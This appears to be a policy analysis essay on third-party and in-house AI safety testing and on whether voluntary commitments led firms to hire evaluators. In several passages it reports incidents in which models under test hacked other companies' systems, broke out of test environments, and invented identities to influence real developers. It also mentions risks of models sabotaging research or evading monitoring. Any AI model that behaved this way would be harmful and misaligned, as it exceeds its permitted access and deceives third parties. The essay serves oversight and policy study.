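In early August 2026, Meta confirmed that Muse Spark had hacked into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had given the model internet access, according to *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7 San Francisco. Irregular replied that the model hadn't escaped from a secure environment or done anything sophisticated, and that the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed the week before. OpenAI (2026) had just reported that its models had also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests.

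One supplier's mistake had therefore reached three competing developers. If each had built its own tests, they would surely have made mistakes too, but probably not the same one at about the same time.

Anthropic's employees found the problem by checking their own records. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a different test. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its past test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the fault until then. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July.

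It isn't clear how Meta learned of its own incident, but the dates suggest that OpenAI learned of its incident because a competitor's employees went back and looked. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident. In a wider search, Anthropic had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an automated scan. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This suggests that a small team with good AI tools may be able to do such checks, though someone still has to decide to do them.

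The usual privacy terms for outside evaluations could leave employees without the records that Anthropic's staff searched. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai all told the Future of Life Institute that they neither log nor keep outside evaluators' questions or the model's answers. This protects the questions and prevents a developer from studying a test in order to beat it.

A company that had outsourced all its evaluations would have depended on Irregular to find and report Irregular's own mistake. Irregular's public account had little detail. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a University of Surrey computer scientist, complaining that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular gave no total number of incidents and traced the problem to a single test scenario, although Anthropic had described three incidents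 in three different scenarios.

Irregular had some excuse. It said its investigation was continuing and it had waited for its customers to disclose the incidents themselves. By its count, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software is little help because it flags nearly everything a model does in a hacking test. Irregular has since promised more human review of what models do and a team to question its safety assumptions.

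The customers could also have done more. Anthropic wrote that checks on either side might have prevented the incidents, and it promised to scrutinize its suppliers more closely. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how evaluators should isolate and monitor those tests, and when testing must stop. Scrutinizing suppliers and setting these terms requires employees who understand the tests.

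Meta's statement attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that Meta was investigating and would publish its findings. The newsletter writer Brittney Ball (2026) later complained in *This Week In AI Docs* that Meta's retrospective had devoted fifteen words to the website its model breached.

### What a few weeks of access leaves out

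The AI Security Institute has described testing in stages. A light, mostly automated round takes one or two weeks, including checks and a report. If the results are worrying, more careful tests take another week or two, and the most intensive work, such as trials with human participants, can take several more weeks. The longest access OpenAI gave before the release of GPT-5 was between two and three weeks. An institute that found something alarming in the first round could therefore run out of time before reaching the tests best able to explain it.

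Outside evaluators don't seem to be getting longer access. Google DeepMind reported a maximum of three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by July 2026 its maximum was two to three weeks.

Outsiders also see little of a model's training. Meta tested Muse Spark at regular intervals during training. OpenAI gave outside evaluators some early versions of GPT-5, but developers decide which versions outsiders see. A developer may also change the model after the tests. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety evaluations, though the company described the changes. Employees can rerun a test the same day, but an outsider has to ask for access again.

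A company can start using a model internally before outside evaluators finish testing it. OpenAI told the institute that it had deployed GPT-5 widely inside the company before outside safety tests ended. xAI and Z.ai reported that theirs ended before such deployment. The order matters most for loss of control, because a model that could sabotage research or evade monitoring could do so on the developer's own computers before any customer used it. The institute has told OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use.

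The decision to release is even harder to hand over to outside evaluators. Meta names none among those who worked with its two decision-makers on Muse Spark. Apollo could report its findings to Meta and publish them, but it couldn't delay the launch.

Outside results also go out of date. Meta announced two more capable models in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), less than six months after its report on Muse Spark. A company that relies on contracts has to arrange new ones for each new model, when its competitors may want the same evaluators.

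Outside testing also takes staff time, because employees have to prepare what the evaluators need. Under the European code, companies are supposed to give evaluators information about the model, past test results, versions with the fewest safeguards, computing power and engineering support.

### Employees have conflicts of interest too

People who favour outside testing can reply that employees are no more reliable. Employees' salaries, and often their shares, depend on the company whose product they might delay, and senior managers can overrule them. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

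In-house tests also go wrong. The break-out that prompted Anthropic's review happened in OpenAI's own testing, and OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's staff worked quickly in July, but they had held records of the first Irregular incidents since April and had not noticed the incidents.

Government evaluators have had incidents too. In late July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the AI Security Institute had deliberately given them access. In the most serious case, according to ComplexDiscovery, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to try to influence real software developers. Monitoring detected the activity on the third day after the test began, and the institute contained it within about an hour. The institute then published the number of actions and which models took them, and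 committed to an independent review. Irregular, which has paying customers to protect, disclosed much less.

This record is a good reason not to trust employees alone, but it doesn't support having no in-house evaluators. Employees are more likely to judge a result leniently, and outsiders are more likely to lack the time or access to get one, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. Apollo noticed something about Muse Spark that Meta couldn't have put in context, and METR noticed that Amazon had left filters running during its simulations. Anthropic's staff caught a fault that Irregular had missed.

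So far, the law requires only disclosure. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, and a company can comply by reporting that none did.

After its own incidents, Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had earlier proposed giving METR all the transcripts. Anthropic's employees had found the problem, but they also had an interest in how serious it looked.

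## Did the Seoul promise cause the hiring?

The Seoul promise probably led several companies to publish a framework, or to publish one sooner, but there is little evidence that it led them to hire testers. Amazon and Meta, the late adopters with the clearest signs of a team, had other reasons to build one. Their models were improving, their rivals already had testers, and new laws were coming. Both had also promised the White House much the same testing ten months before Seoul.

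Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the summit. The available evidence is the order of events and a few comparisons between companies that made different promises.

### The documents followed the deadline

The best evidence that the promise had an effect is the timing of the frameworks. METR dates the first ones to September 2023, but all nine late adopters that have published a framework did so in the ten months between the summit and March 2025. It's hard to see why G42, Cohere and xAI would all have published the same kind of document in early 2025 without the Paris deadline.

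Some of the frameworks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's, also cite the Seoul commitments. This is weaker evidence, because adding a citation takes little effort and pleases the governments that organised the summit.

A published framework could lead to hiring. Somebody has to run the tests it describes, and staff who want a bigger testing budget can point to the company's public promise. Amazon fits this account best. It published its framework in February 2025 and, five months later, its first report on whether a model had crossed the framework's thresholds. Amazon may have hired people for that work or assigned it to existing staff.

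The visible signs of staffing don't cluster around the deadline as the documents do.

| Date | Possible causes | Signs of testing staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | Microsoft's AI Red Team |
| July to September 2023 | White House commitments; Frontier Model Forum founded | |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | | Meta's first public cyber tests; Naver's Future AI Center |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; final approval of the EU's AI Act; Amazon and Meta join the Forum | |
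| February 2025 | Paris deadline | |
| Mid-2025 | EU duties begin in August | Meta brings in people from Scale AI; xAI reports four safety staff; Amazon's first report |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | |
| March to April 2026 | | Naver's AI Safety Center; Meta's first Muse Spark report |

None of these signs falls between the Seoul summit and the Paris deadline, when the promise should have affected hiring most. This is only moderate evidence against a large effect, because companies seldom announce that they have hired an evaluator, and a test report can appear a year after its authors joined.

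### Better models, rivals and laws

As a company's models improve, it has more to test and more to fear from a disaster. Meta would probably have wanted evaluators by the time it built Muse Spark, which it classed as "high risk" without safeguards, even if it had never made the Seoul promise. This also explains why several signatories with weaker models have so little evaluation work to show. It doesn't explain why xAI reported only four safety staff while it was competing with the leading developers.

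Competition had mixed effects. Meta seems to have gained some of its evaluators through its deal with Scale AI, which was mainly an attempt to catch up with rivals. Competition may therefore be part of the reason for the best-documented arrival of testers at any late adopter. But it also gives companies a reason to keep tests short, and Devin Kim alleges in a lawsuit against xAI that safety work lost out there.

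Whether the law explains the hiring depends on timing. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so companies selling in Europe knew from the start that binding duties would follow their voluntary commitments. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's governor signed the state's AI law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

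These laws came too late to be the main reason for the first frameworks. Expected European duties may have encouraged some companies to prepare, but the Paris deadline fits the timing much better. The laws better explain later changes. xAI revised its framework two days before the California law took effect, and its next version followed the European code of practice. Meta promised to give its head of risk enough people and money in April 2026, after both sets of duties had begun.

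The Seoul promise may also have led to some hiring indirectly, by making the laws easier to pass. Lawmakers can more easily require a document when a dozen companies already publish one.

### A similar promise in 2023

Seven of the seventeen late adopters had already made a promise about testing. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft signed voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Cohere, IBM and Nvidia signed in September. The first item in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is "internal and external red-teaming" for risks including biology and cyberattacks. The Seoul preamble uses the same phrase. For these seven, Seoul added the framework and the thresholds.

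The September signatories' promise was in one way broader than the one they made in Seoul. The model-specific parts of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) apply to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Nvidia therefore couldn't justify leaving such a model untested by saying it was behind the frontier, as it arguably could under the Seoul text. The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

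In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies kept those commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They counted only what the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole group settled the disagreements.

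The average score was 53 per cent. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten averaged 40.7. All six members scored higher than every non-member.

The study shows only a correlation between Forum membership and better behavior by companies. Joining may help, since the Forum publishes technical advice on putting safety frameworks into practice, but there are several other possible explanations.

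One explanation is that richer and more safety-minded companies were more likely to join the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, seven months before the evidence cutoff, and the scores include things they had done since early 2023. The Seoul summit was also that month, so even a sudden improvement at either company could have come from the Forum or the summit.

Another possible explanation is early signing. All six Forum members had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and the seven companies that signed then averaged 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 for those that signed in September. Inflection is the only company that signed early and stayed out of the Forum. It scored 36.7 per cent, but it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft by then, so its score is weak evidence that membership matters more than early signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories'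 ordinary business practices already suited the commitments.

The scoring also favours members slightly. One of the 30 questions is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information about risks, and the researchers awarded that point largely for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. This accounts for about three points of the 34-point gap. The gap also shrinks to 23 points if we compare only late adopters. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft averaged 69 per cent, while Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Nvidia averaged 46.

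The study covers a different set of promises, and much of it is unrelated to severe risks. Companies could earn points for watermarking images, protecting children or supporting research on climate change. Three questions dealt with red-teaming. The researchers found public evidence of internal red-teaming at all six members and at Nvidia, but at none of the other nine companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had covered every risk on the White House's list.

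More than a year after making the White House promise to test for biological and cyber risks, none of the seven late adopters in the study had published enough to show that it was doing all the promised tests. They may have done more in private. But if the White House promise had little visible effect on testing in that time, we shouldn't assume that a similar promise made in Seoul had a large effect.

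The question closest to staffing was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To pass, a company needed evidence of a named team with enough resources or authority. Google and Inflection passed, while Anthropic and OpenAI failed. Trust and safety teams mostly handle misuse of products, so these results are almost no evidence of who employs evaluators.

### The White House Accord of 2026

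Companies made a more explicit promise about staff two years after Seoul. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's owner SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of controls in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced the dates Stan lists.

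| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap for monitoring models' abilities and alignment | 31 December 2026 |
| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

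A Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post gives the same deadlines for the team and the auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have established testing programmes, also made the promise, so it doesn't show that the six lacked teams. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's measures or had promised them before.

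The new team may not consist of evaluators anyway. Under the Accord, the team checks that the company's controls work and that somebody fixes the problems. Dangerous capability evaluations fit better in the first layer, which covers monitoring of cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment. The team would then resemble internal audit, which is weak at most of these companies. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI no credit for internal audit in 2025. The White House's December statement describes the team more loosely, as one that will monitor model safety, so a company could probably meet that description with either evaluators or auditors.

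The Accord also shows why a company's signature on a promise is weak evidence that the promise led it to build a team. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that he circulated the draft himself. Meta had published three long test reports by then, and a company that helps to write a promise is unlikely to include much that it finds hard to keep. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Amazon has published far more about its testing for severe risks than Nvidia, which did sign.

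If the six companies hire people this winter, the Accord won't be the only possible reason. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) connects the Accord to pressure on the administration after AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

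As far as is publicly known, no company had named its new team or its auditor by 6 December. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

### What would separate the causes

Archived job advertisements would probably be the easiest evidence to collect, because they are dated and describe the work. If Seoul mattered, the late adopters should have advertised for biologists, security researchers and elicitation specialists between mid-2024 and early 2025, and their hiring should have grown faster than at comparable companies that hadn't signed, such as Alibaba. If the laws mattered more, the advertisements should cluster in the second half of 2025. If stronger models were the cause, each company should have recruited in the months before its own big releases. Advertisements would miss people recruited through personal contacts or, as at Meta, through a deal with another firm.

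The Accord allows a cleaner comparison because Nvidia and SpaceX signed it, while Amazon and Microsoft did not. A burst of hiring at only Nvidia and SpaceX would be decent evidence that the promise had an effect, but a rise at all four companies would suggest a shared cause, such as the summer's break-ins.

Budgets would be more informative because they show when a company decided to spend the money. If a company had cited Seoul in a June 2024 budget request for six new evaluators, that would be close to proof that the promise caused the hiring there. Budgets would also show whether the money went to permanent staff, contractors or computing power.

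Former employees could explain which arguments persuaded company leaders. Kim's lawsuit is the closest thing to such testimony. According to the published account, he warned xAI's leaders about breaking the law, not about breaking the Seoul promise. That fits the legal explanation, but someone suing over his dismissal has good reason to emphasise illegality, and he may have made other arguments at the time.

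Auditors could find out when each evaluator joined and who approved the post, if companies allowed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends audits this broad, covering the whole organisation and how it makes safety decisions as well as individual models. But the Accord's auditors will report to a committee of each company's board, so the public may never see what they find.

Companies could also publish the answer themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report on their actions six months after making a promise, partly to show which actions they would not have taken otherwise. For the Accord, that would be the end of March 2027. A useful report would give the number of evaluators the company employed before and after it signed.
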